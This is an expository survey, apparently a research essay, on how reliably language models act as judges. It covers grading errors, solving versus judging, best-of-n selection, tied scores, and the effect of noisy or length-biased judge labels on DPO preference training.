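A judge may mark a wrong answer correct even when it can solve the problem itself. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers by LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders, and counted how often it called a wrong answer correct.

| What GPT-4 did | Failures in 20 gradings |
|---|---|
| Graded with the default prompt | 14 |
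| Solved the problem first, then graded | 6 |
| Graded with its own separately written solution as a reference | 3 |

GPT-4 could solve at least some of the problems it misgraded when it got them on their own, but the answers in the prompt misled it. Having the judge write a solution before grading helps, although it can still copy mistakes if the prompt already contains two wrong answers. Writing the solution separately, without those answers in the prompt, avoids this, but the drop from six failures to three is too small to show that it works better than writing the solution with the answers in view.

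In this test GPT-4's own solutions helped a great deal, while in the later study a judge's own answers didn't help on questions it had got wrong. These results are consistent, because a judge's own solution can keep the responses from distracting it only if it can solve the problem. Otherwise the judge is using a wrong answer as its reference.

### Comparing solving with judging

Tan and colleagues compared the two abilities directly by having four models solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge the pairs. These are GPT-4o's results:

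| Category | Solving | Judging | Solve and match (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 48.7% | 50.6% | 55–74% |
| Reasoning | 53.1% | 54.1% | 59–77% |
| Mathematics | 58.9% | 75.0% | 63–79% |
| Coding | 73.8% | 59.5% | 76–87% |
| All pairs | 54.6% | 56.6% | 60–77% |

Overall solving and judging scores were nearly equal for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (64.6% solving, 64.3% judging) and Llama-3.1-405B (57.7% and 56.9%). Gemini 1.5 Pro did somewhat better at judging (47.1%) than at solving (40.3%). Tan and colleagues conclude that a judge's ability to check solutions is closely tied to its ability to solve the problem.

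Equal scores don't mean that judging and solving are equally hard, because guessing raises a judge's score much more than a solver's. A solver that guesses on an exam question with ten options is right 10% of the time, and one that guesses at a programming problem is almost never right. A judge that guesses scores between 25% and 50%, depending on whether it picks the same response again when their order is swapped.

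The last column of the table allows for this. It estimates the score of a judge that solves the problem itself and picks the response that matches its answer. Suppose it solves a share s of the problems, and picks the correct response half the time when its own answer is wrong. Then

chance that one verdict is right = s + (1 − s) / 2

For GPT-4o, with s = 0.546, this is 77%. JudgeBench requires the right verdict in both orders, so the expected score is 77% if the two verdicts always agree and 0.77 × 0.77, or about 60%, if they are independent. GPT-4o's actual score of 56.6% is below both. The other three models also score two to five points below the lower estimate. By this estimate, seeing the two responses helped the judges no more than solving the problem and matching the answers would have. They may fall short partly because a model that gets the problem wrong often reaches the same answer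 as the wrong response, and so picks that response more than half the time.

In mathematics, all four models scored higher at judging responses than at solving the problems, by 5 to 27 points. Tan and colleagues take this to mean that errors in maths are easier to spot. They may be right, but GPT-4o's judging score of 75.0% is within the range it could reach by solving each problem itself and matching its answer to the responses, so it may not have checked any of their steps.

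All four models were worse at judging programs than at writing them, by 14 points for GPT-4o, 17 for Llama, 24 for Claude and 38 for Gemini. There were only 42 coding pairs, so the individual gaps are uncertain, but all four are in the same direction. Having written a correct program doesn't help the judge much, since two correct programs can look completely different. The judge has to trace each response's code or think of an input that breaks it, which is probably why o3-mini's coding score rose so much with longer reasoning.

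### Picking the stronger model's answer

A judge that can't tell which answer is correct may still do well if it can tell which one came from the better model. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this using eight open models as both solvers and judges on three sets of maths problems. The judge saw two answers and had to decide whether the first, the second, both or neither was correct. Judges were more than 95% accurate when both answers were correct and least accurate when both were wrong, so here too the typical error was to accept a wrong answer as correct.

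The researchers then looked at problems that one model answered correctly and the other got wrong. The judge's accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the correct answer came from the model that was much better at maths overall, but was often below 20% when it came from the weaker model.

A judge can usually do well by favouring the stronger model. Suppose model A solves 80% of the problems, model B solves 40%, and their errors are independent. Only A is right on 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, of the problems, and only B is right on 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. A judge that always picked A would therefore be right on 86% of the problems that exactly one model solves, without reading any of the maths. If the models were equally good, this strategy would do no better than chance. JudgeBench rules it out, which probably helps explain why judges score low on that benchmark.

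Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly and that judges respond to the style. To support this, they trained simple classifiers on word choice and sentence structure, which predicted 70% to 75% of the judges' verdicts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a classifier could score well by always predicting the most common verdict, which may be "both correct".

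Shared errors could also produce much of the pattern. When a weak model solves a problem that a strong one gets wrong, the problem often has a feature that misleads strong models, and it may mislead the judge too. The judge would then prefer the stronger model's answer, regardless of style, because it had reached the same wrong conclusion. Some of these cases will be lucky guesses by the weak model or mistakes in the answer key. Having one model rewrite all the answers in the same style would help separate the effect of shared errors from the effect of style.

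The judges were much better at comparing models than at comparing answers. The large judges consistently picked the better model of each pair, and the small ones did so more than 90% of the time. But taking the judge's preferred answer improved on the better model's own accuracy by an average of only 0.9 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 14B and 0.3 for Llama 3.1 70B. On average, having the judge solve the problem itself and taking a majority vote of the three answers worked at least as well.

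### When checking is easier than solving

The results so far suggest that a judge needs to be able to solve a problem in order to grade it, but some problems are much easier to check than to solve. One MT-Bench question asks for a value of x that makes 4x³ − 9x − 14 equal to zero. Finding it takes some algebra or a lucky guess, but checking x = 2 only requires substituting it to get 32 − 18 − 14 = 0. To check the figure of $7,875 in the telephone lease problem, however, a judge has to know the accounting rule.

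An extreme case is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Nobody knows a fast way to do this in a large network, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses this task in an experiment and also proves that a model can learn to verify answers without learning to generate them. The proof concerns language models used as reward models, which score a response by how much training has raised its probability. Suppose training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a billion to two in a billion and leaves that of a wrong route unchanged. The correct route now gets the higher score, although the model will still almost never write it.

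The proof shows that the two abilities can differ, but not that they usually do in chatbots. Better evidence comes from the small reward models that did well on JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues concluded from the early ones that a weak model can learn to judge a stronger one, and Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model from 2025 later matched o3-mini. A model of that size would probably struggle to solve most of these problems in a single attempt. Unless its training data included the test problems, it seems to have learned from preference data to recognise correct solutions that it couldn't produce.

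The evidence is mixed on whether models can check facts more easily than they can state them. An earlier study found no advantage for checking over answering when the model Qwen-2 was tested on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. *The Future of Facts* (2026) argues that checking can still be easier for facts in general, and attributes the Qwen-2 result to facts that are well covered in the training data. Checking adds little when a model already knows a fact well enough to state it reliably. *The Future of Facts* also cites research in which models generated good answers more reliably than they verified them, though on a different kind of task.

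If a model is better at checking answers than producing them, that advantage may also shrink as developers use it. When a model trains repeatedly on its own verdicts, it gets better at producing the answers it already recognises as good. *The Future of Facts* discusses a theory that the model's ability to generate answers then converges with its ability to verify them. Once they converge, training on its own verdicts can't improve the model much further.

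### How many human labels a judge can save

Whether checking is easier also determines how much a judge can help evaluate a new model that may be better than the judge. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) begins by showing that using the judge's answers as the answer key can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the judge gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Two better models get the same 80 right, and the first gets 5 more right while the second gets 15 more. Each extra correct answer differs from the judge's and is marked wrong, so the first model scores 95 and the second 85, even though the second is better.

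A judge that is usually right can still make such mistakes. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is right about each model's responses 85% of the time, and nothing else is known about its errors, its ranking is only guaranteed to be correct for models more than 30 percentage points apart. For the same guarantee with models two points apart, the judge would need to be right more than 99% of the time.

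The usual remedy combines many cheap verdicts with a few human labels. The judge grades thousands of responses, people label a small sample of them, and the average difference between the labels and the verdicts on that sample corrects the judge's overall score. This removes the bias, but it saves only a limited number of labels. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdict and the human label. Even with unlimited verdicts,

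labels needed with the judge ≥ (1 − ρ²) × labels needed without it

No unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better. Dorner and colleagues then prove that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. Such a judge can therefore at most halve the number of human labels needed.

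The reason is that the judge's errors are then at least as common as the failures it has to detect. Suppose a new model gets 900 out of 1,000 responses right, and the judge is wrong about 100 of the 1,000. If all the judge's errors are correct responses that it marks as wrong, it marks 200 responses as wrong, and only half of them are. Only human labels can reveal that fraction. The squared correlation between the judge's grades and the human labels (ρ²) is 0.44 here, so 560 labels combined with the judge's grades give the same precision as 1,000 labels alone. If the judge instead misses 50 of the wrong responses and marks 50 correct ones as wrong, ρ² drops to 0.20, and the same precision takes about 800 labels.

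The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task. Suppose a model solves only 60% of a set of problems, but a judge can tell with 97% accuracy whether each solution is correct. If the judge accepts wrong solutions as often as it rejects correct ones, ρ² is about 0.88, and 120 labels with the judge give as precise an estimate as 1,000 without it. In experiments on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings of more than half, and only when the best models available judged much weaker ones.

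## Picking the best of several answers to one prompt

In best-of-n selection, a judge picks the best of a few responses to one prompt. A judge's errors can average out across prompts when it ranks systems, but that doesn't help here, because a user who gets a poor choice doesn't benefit from good choices on other prompts. A March 2026 study tested GPT-5 on this task with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four candidate responses. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100 without seeing the other three, and the study compared these scores with a stored set of reference scores.

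The candidates were similar. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same collection. In that collection, Llama 3.3 70B wrote two of the four responses under identical instructions and a third under a different system prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B wrote the fourth. The reference scores came from GPT-5, not people, and it scored each response once. If the data are the same, the test partly measures how well GPT-5 matches its own earlier scores, and noise in either set of scores lowers the match.

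### Agreement about prompts and agreement about candidates

Across all the responses, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Much of that correlation comes from differences between prompts. Suppose a judge gives 90 to all four answers to a request for a pancake recipe, and 50 to all four answers to a question about an obscure court case that none of the models can answer correctly. If the reference scores are also higher for the recipes, the correlation will be high, even though the judge's identical scores can't show which recipe is best.

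To isolate the useful part, one can subtract each prompt's average from its four scores and correlate what remains. This within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. The two levels combine as follows, where a is the share of the judge's variance that lies between prompts and b is the same share for the reference scores:

overall correlation = √(ab) × correlation between prompt averages + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) × within-prompt correlation

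Here a was 74% and b was 81%, so the within-prompt term contributes 0.22 × 0.27, or 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts got good answers. A judge that agreed equally well about the prompts but scored the candidates for each one at random would still reach 0.41, and one that also ordered and spaced the candidates perfectly would reach only 0.63.

### How much of the possible gain the judge captures

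A more direct measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge's choices achieve:

recovery = (value of judge's choice − value of random choice) / (value of best candidate − value of random choice)

On a scale where random choice scores 0% and perfect choice scores 100%, GPT-5 scored 21.0%, with a margin of error of about two points. It picked the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance.

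Recovery takes account of how much worse a wrong choice is than the best one. In the study's example, four candidates are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and yields about 0.74 on average, 0.16 less than the best candidate. If the first candidate were worth 0.71 instead, the same tie would lose less than 0.02.

In the main test, even the best possible choice would have gained fairly little over a random one. The study's other results imply that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a random choice scored about 0.76, GPT-5's choice 0.78 and the best candidate 0.85. The 0.85 is probably too high, because the candidate with the highest reference score got it partly by luck. A noisy grader would give different scores to four equally good responses, and no judge could recover the apparent gain from picking the highest. Some of the 79% of the possible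 gain that GPT-5 missed may therefore come from noise in the scores of nearly equal responses.

The study repeated the analysis on 512 maths prompts, using whether the answer was correct as the reference. The judge again missed much of the gain on hard pairs, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.30 and recovery of about 30%, so noisy references can't be the whole explanation.

Five judges scored a shared sample of 500 Arena prompts:

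| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied comparisons | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 19% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation in every row. This is what a simple model predicts. If quality and scores are both normally distributed within a prompt and scores never tie, the expected recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, whatever the number of candidates. GPT-5's 21.0% is six points below the 27% that this model gives. (The study also offers rough targets, such as a correlation of 0.42 for 50% recovery. The same curve gives 25% recovery at a correlation of 0.17, which GPT-5 exceeded while recovering less, so the targets are optimistic.)

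GPT-5.2's result shows that the reference scores contain a consistent signal that a judge can match. But if GPT-5 produced those scores, a closely related model may match them partly because both favor the same kinds of answers. The five judges might rank differently if human ratings were the reference.

Recovery also depends on which candidates are in the pool. Adding deliberately unhelpful responses raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. The judge correctly ordered 98.2% of the pairs that included an unhelpful response, but was no better at choosing among the original four responses.

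### Tied scores

GPT-5 could have used 101 scores but used only about 20, and two thirds of the comparisons between candidates for the same prompt were tied. The larger problem is that the judge gives similar responses to one prompt the same few scores, not that it uses only about 20 overall. If it had spread its scores evenly and independently over 20 values, only 5% of comparisons would have been tied. In a simulation with a fixed amount of noise, reducing continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while reducing them to five lowered it to 40.8%.

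Other judges bunch their scores too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that 12 judges usually gave preferred responses more than 8 out of 10, and rejected ones only slightly less. Agreement can reach 92.6% if ties count as correct, but is far lower if they don't. How much judges bunch their scores depends on the model. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of research-level maths, two GPT-OSS judges used most of a ten-point scale, while two Qwen3 judges, especially the larger one, gave most solutions scores close to 10.

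Ties also make published results for best-of-n selection ambiguous. Suppose a judge gives its top score to three of ten responses, and two of those three are correct. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) scores this case as 0 for the worst way of breaking the tie, 1 for the best, and 2/3 for the average, which is what a user who picks at random among the three can expect. The benchmark also measures gain from a different baseline, the response a model writes when it always takes the most probable next word, so a judge that beats random choice can still have a negative score.

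Rescaling the scores doesn't help. A correction that turns every 85 into 78 and every 90 into 84 may make the average more accurate, but it keeps the same order of candidates and the same ties. Another correction in the study took length into account and so gave tied responses different scores. Averaged over the five judges, recovery rose by 2.6 points, but the judges ordered pairs correctly 3.7 points less often, so this correction often broke ties the wrong way.

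Scoring each response several times and averaging the results breaks many ties, because averages can take more values. On a sample of 500 prompts, at least two candidates shared the top score 99% of the time. Averaging five scores per response cut this to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so breaking a tie evidently didn't lead to a better choice in most cases. Rescoring only the two leading candidates, and only when their scores were close, gave 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

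### Comparing candidates directly

A judge that sees two responses together can notice a difference that is too small to change either score. The study tested this on 7,000 pairs, judging each pair both ways:

| Method | Tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

The instructions for direct comparison allowed a tie only when the responses were truly indistinguishable, which explains some of the drop in ties. A forced choice could have been arbitrary, but these mostly weren't. On pairs that separate scoring had left tied, the direct verdict was right 66.3% of the time at the smallest gaps in reference score and 94.1% at the largest. The judge could therefore detect many differences that its scores didn't show. (Direct comparison does bring back position bias.)

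The 61.2% overstates what to expect on close candidates, because the 7,000 pairs included easy control pairs. With two candidates, picking the better one gains half the gap over a random choice, and picking the worse one loses half the gap. It follows that

recovery = 2 × accuracy − 1

where accuracy weights each pair by its gap and counts a tie as half right. The 61.2% therefore means a weighted accuracy of 80.6%, and pairs with large gaps dominate it. Suppose 80% of pairs have a gap of 0.05 and a judge gets 60% of them right, while the other 20% have a gap of 0.40 and it gets 98% right. Recovery is 20% on the close pairs but 71% overall.

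With four candidates the benefit is less certain. An exploratory analysis of the available comparisons gave a recovery of 51.3%, against 20.7% for separate scores, but almost no prompt had all six of the comparisons that four candidates require. When the study ran all six, direct comparison did worse:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
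| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

For GPT-4.1-mini, the six comparisons also used 2.4 times as many tokens. The samples of 100 and 40 prompts are too small to show that direct comparison is harmful. Scaled up from the 5,000-prompt test, their margins of error would be about 16 and 25 points, more than the difference between the methods in either row.

In the second row, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with separate scores, compared with 21.0% in the main test. That difference is much too large to be due to the choice of 40 prompts, so the two runs probably also differed in their settings or reference scores. The 21.0% is therefore better read as the result of one setup than as a measure of GPT-5's ability.

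### Several samples from one model

Users of best-of-n selection often draw all candidates from one model. In the study's pilot of this setup, Llama 3.3 70B wrote four responses to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but recovery was only 2.2%.

That figure is almost useless for predicting how well the judge would do on more prompts. By the same scaling, its margin of error is about 32 points, so the data fit both a judge that is worse than random and one that recovers 30%. The judge picked the best candidate 27.4% of the time, or on 6.6 of the 24 prompts, compared with six for random guessing.

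Larger tests use problems with checkable answers. In *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), models wrote 16 solutions to each problem and then judged their own work. In one example, a small Qwen3 model scored each of its programs separately and gave 12 of them 10 out of 10, although only four of the 16 were correct. The program it chose this way was too slow for large inputs, but it found a correct one when it compared programs directly. In another example, the only correct program got 8 and a wrong one got 10, so tied scores weren't the only problem with scoring programs separately.

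Direct comparison raised the number of programming contest problems that GPT-OSS-20B solved from 109 to 121 out of 165. The largest gain, ten percentage points, was on a maths competition with only 30 problems, so it amounts to three more correct answers. Extra computation could explain part of the advantage, since the method makes up to three comparisons per candidate. But direct comparison also did better when both methods had the same number of calls. With 64 calls per problem, including those used to generate the solutions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on programming with direct comparison and 33% with separate scores.

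Singh and colleagues' method compares each candidate mainly with others of similar standing, on the grounds that close comparisons are the most informative. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* that verdicts on close comparisons also vary more from run to run. They instead shuffle the candidates into random groups of four, have the model score each group together, and average the scores over many shuffles. This beat both separate scoring and Singh and colleagues' method by two to seven points on maths and puzzles, and roughly matched the better of the two on programming. Larger groups weren't always better: groups of eight led to more consistent errors on programming problems.

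To explain why more judging eventually stops helping, Buvanesh and colleagues split the error on each pair of a correct and an incorrect solution. If p is the probability that the incorrect one scores at least as high, then

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Averaging more scores pushes p towards 0 or 1, which removes the variance. As with position bias, though, repetition doesn't correct a consistent error, so the bias disappears only if p goes to 0.

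In their experiments, variance kept falling with more computation while bias levelled off. They estimate that bias would eventually make up 91% to 99% of the ranking error. With 128 candidates per problem, the chosen solution was correct on average 14.3 percentage points less often than a perfect judge's choice. These were small models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also levelled off about nine points below a perfect choice when choosing among eight of its own attempts at computer tasks.

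These are all hard pairs, so a better judge could avoid the remaining errors. Using a different model as the judge may reduce them. In a preliminary experiment, replacing Qwen3.5-4B's verdicts on its own solutions with other models' verdicts lowered the bias, presumably because the other models don't make all the same mistakes.

The March 2026 study also did not train a model, so its recovery figures apply to choosing among finished responses. Training a model on the same kind of judge verdicts repeats that choice over many prompts and changes the model that writes the next responses.

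## Preference labels when the trained model's answers are nearly equal

Preference training often runs in rounds. *LegalDrill* (2026) describes a cycle in which the current model helps generate preference pairs, training on them produces the next model, and that model starts another round. Researchers call two responses sampled from the model being trained an on-policy pair, because "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for that model. Pairs written by other models are off-policy.

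New samples keep the labels relevant to the mistakes the model makes now, but they also tend to be closer together. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 30% of its answers. If two samples err independently, exactly one of them contains a mistake on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, of prompts. Once training has cut the mistakes to 5%, that share is under 10%. (A very weak model moves the other way at first, because the share peaks when half of the answers contain a mistake.)

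Many of the remaining pairs will be near ties. Others will be hard pairs, because the mistakes left after training are probably ones the model can't easily detect, and a judge of similar ability may miss them too.

### Llama 2's graded preferences

*Llama 2* (2023) documents this change in the training of Meta's Llama 2 chatbots. Human annotators wrote a prompt, saw two responses and had to choose one. They also graded the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 and totaled about 1.4 million. It used them to train reward models, which guided the training of successive chatbots. It kept collecting comparisons because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on responses unlike those it learned from.

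Over successive batches, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" labels rose dramatically and the share of "significantly better" labels fell, though the paper plots these shares without giving percentages. Meta attributes the shift to better chatbots, which left annotators choosing between two equally good responses. That probably explains most of the change, but annotators also moved from simple prompts to complex ones, which can make a real difference harder to see. The lowest grade doesn't separate pairs that differ little from pairs the annotator couldn't judge. The two responses also came from different variants of the model, at varying temperatures, so they were probably less alike than two samples from one model would have been.

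The next table shows how often Meta's two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, preferred the response the annotator had chosen. Each model was tested on its own kind of data, and guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
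| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

The table covers reward models trained on human labels, not AI judges, but their agreement with human raters declines in the same pattern. Some of the decline comes from the annotators, who also agreed with one another less on similar responses. The paper gives no figures for the annotators' agreement, so the table can't show how much better the reward models could have done.

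At these accuracies, changing the mix of pairs across the four grades from 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% would lower the helpfulness model's overall score from 70% to 62%.

Meta tested GPT-4 as an AI judge on the same test sets by asking it to choose the better answer. It matched the annotators 58.6% of the time on helpfulness and 58.1% on safety. GPT-4's much higher rate of agreement with people on MT-Bench excludes ties, while here both GPT-4 and the annotators had to pick a winner for every pair.

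### AI labels by round

A similar but much smaller record exists for AI labels. Long, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, trained a chatbot for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a client's own reasons for change. A second model played the client. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored the coach's replies on three criteria. After allowing for how the conversation continued, one reply counted as preferred over another if it was at least as good on all three and better on at least one. Training ran for 13 rounds.

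A trained practitioner then judged 20 pairs from each of four rounds without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. The practitioner's verdicts matched the AI judge's on 90% of pairs in round 3, 80% in round 6, 65% in round 9 and 75% in round 12. Long and colleagues suggest that early pairs often contained one clear error, such as unsolicited advice, while later ones differed only in timing or phrasing.

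The decline is in the expected direction, but the evidence for it is weak. With 20 pairs a round and one rater, the drop from 85% in the first two samples to 70% in the last two is within sampling error. The explanation is also a hypothesis. If small gaps caused the disagreements, agreement should have been higher on the pairs with the largest score gaps, but it was 77.5% both for the ten largest gaps in each round and for all 20. (All 20 came from the top of each round's list, so the range of gaps may have been too narrow to show an effect. Ordinary pairs may have had lower agreement.)

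Long and colleagues also trained a coach against a client that never changed. That coach's scores stayed near 3 out of 5 from round 5 onwards, while the coach whose client learned to be more difficult reached 4.25. They think the fixed client stopped producing situations where one reply was clearly better, but they don't report how many usable pairs each round produced. The test used a difficult client from the other training run, which the coach trained against the fixed client had never practised with. These scores also came from GPT-5.4-mini's rubric, so some of the rise to 4.25 may reflect that judge's preferences.

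Two studies found that AI judges also struggle to tell versions apart in loops that improve a single answer instead of training a model on successive rounds of its own pairs. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), an AI judge decided whether each rewrite of an answer improved on the last. It was consistent on early rewrites but appeared to guess once successive versions barely differed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored repeated attempts to extract a table from a document. It gave equal scores to 49.1% of differing pairs on one dataset and 37.5% on another. Even among pairs whose similarity to the correct table differed by at least 0.05, it tied 42.2% and 23.6%, respectively.

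### The effect of wrong labels on DPO

How much harm a wrong label does depends on the training method. Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares the model's probability of writing each response with that of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training. For each pair it computes a margin

m = β × [log(P(chosen) / P_ref(chosen)) − log(P(rejected) / P_ref(rejected))]

where β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from the reference. The loss is −log σ(m), with σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with m in place of the quality gap, so σ(m) is the model's implied probability that the chosen response is the better one. Each training step pushes m upwards with a strength of 1 − σ(m).

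*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out that m is zero for every pair before training, so every pair starts with a weight of one half. The formula doesn't include the quality gap, so a near tie gets the same weight as a pair with an obvious winner. The paper also shows, in a simplified model, that the update follows the difference between the two responses' features, so two almost identical texts hardly change the trained model, but two different texts of equal quality can change it a lot.

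Now suppose that A is the better response and that the judge labels such pairs wrongly at a flip rate e. Let m be the margin in favour of A. A correct label pushes towards A with strength 1 − σ(m), and a wrong one pushes towards B with strength σ(m). The average push towards A is

(1 − e)(1 − σ(m)) − e × σ(m) = 1 − e − σ(m)

At the start of training, σ(m) is 0.5, so the push is 0.5 − e. The push reaches zero when σ(m) = 1 − e, and training settles there. For β = 0.5, the last column shows how much the odds of writing A instead of B have grown by that point.

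| Flip rate e | Average push at the start | Implied probability where training settles | Growth in the odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 90% | 81-fold |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% | 9-fold |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 60% | 2.3-fold |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 55% | 1.5-fold |

Training still moves the model in the right direction at a flip rate of 0.45, but slowly and not far. It also needs much more data, because each label still has its full effect and the flipped labels cancel most of the effect of the correct ones. To distinguish the average effect from random variation equally clearly, a developer needs about 176 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 0.45 as at 0.10.

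DPO also gives wrong labels more weight as the model improves. When the model gives the better response an implied 90% probability of being preferred, a correct label has a weight of 0.1 and a wrong one 0.9, so one wrong label cancels nine correct ones. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) criticise DPO for this in *ROPO*, because a model that strongly disagrees with a label may well be right.

They also prove a more general version of the result, which allows for people who disagree. If a share P of people prefer A and the labels then flip at rate e, training settles at

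P + (1 − 2P) × e

If a fraction P of people prefer A and random errors flip a fraction e of the labels, the expected share of labels favoring A is P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e. When 60% of people prefer A, a flip rate of 0.3 lowers that share only from 60% to 54%, and when people are evenly split, flips don't change it. Random errors on near ties therefore mostly waste data. On a hard pair where A is correct and B is wrong, P = 1 and the share is 1 − e, so the same flip rate lowers it from 100% to 70%.

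Judge studies give a rough idea of realistic flip rates for hard pairs. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, GPT-4o's error rates were about 11% on questions it could answer and 35% on questions it couldn't. By the formula, these rates would give average pushes of 0.39 and 0.15 at the start of training, though the study didn't train a model on the verdicts. Disagreement with human votes can't be converted this way, because many of those votes are themselves noisy.

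### When the judge prefers longer answers

The derivation assumes that errors are random. Position bias behaves much like random error if the developer shuffles the order of the responses, but a bias towards length always helps the longer response, so its effects add up.

If a judge picks the longer of two equally good responses 80% of the time, its bias towards length is about 1.4 in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training starts with an average push of 0.30 towards the longer response and settles at an implied probability of 80% for that response.

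Length can influence the labels more than quality does. Suppose 70% of the training pairs are near ties like these. On the other 30%, the judge picks the better response 95% of the time, and the better response is equally often the longer and the shorter one. If we measure each push as the judge's preference above 50%, the average over the whole set is 0.7 × 0.30, or 0.21, towards length and 0.3 × 0.45, or about 0.14, towards quality. A validation test on the clear pairs alone would find 95% accuracy and miss the push towards length.

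Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, studied one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. They prove that different error rates for the two labels can be treated as one overall flip rate. But their noise model assumes that each rate is below one half and doesn't depend on the responses. A length bias breaks both assumptions on close pairs. When the shorter response is slightly better, the length-biased judge in the example would be wrong nearly 80% of the time.

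It is again an inference that training on a biased judge's labels makes a model wordy. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges favour longer responses more than people do, but that doesn't show how much length a model learns from them. The average response in Meta's data grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last, but length bias needn't have been the cause, because humans supplied the labels and the prompts had become more complex.

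### Measured effects of label noise

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong labels affect DPO. They used a 770-million-parameter model trained either to summarise Reddit posts or to answer as an assistant. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, grouped into four on-policy pairs. The researchers treated a larger reward model's preferences as correct and corrupted between 5% and 50% of them. They then counted how often the reward model scored the DPO-trained model's response above the original model's.

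Ten more points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the noise rate was above 40%. The trained model still beat the original more than half the time at 45% noise, but did worse than it at 50%. This fits the derivation fairly well, since going from 10% to 20% noise removes a quarter of the average push, while going from 40% to 45% removes half of what is left.

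Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise. One flipped labels at random, one followed the Bradley–Terry model and so flipped close pairs more often, and one added random errors to the reward scores. At the same overall rate, all three did similar harm. That is a little surprising, because errors on close pairs should reduce quality less. The difference may not show up in win rate, which counts a tiny improvement as much as a large one. None of the three consistently favoured a feature such as length, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a biased judge would do.

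This test is dated because of its models and artificial because a reward model supplies the "truth". The noise rates used as typical are also too high for many uses. Gao and colleagues cite rates of 15% to 34% for AI judges on MT-Bench, taken from the 2023 study. The 34% figure includes cases where only GPT-4 or only the person called a tie.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on statements that express or reject some attitude, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. They compared an attitude whose positive and negative examples were far apart in the model's internal representation with one whose examples were closer together. As more labels were flipped, accuracy on new examples began to fall sooner for the attitude whose examples were closer together. The same pattern appeared with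 DPO and two related methods.

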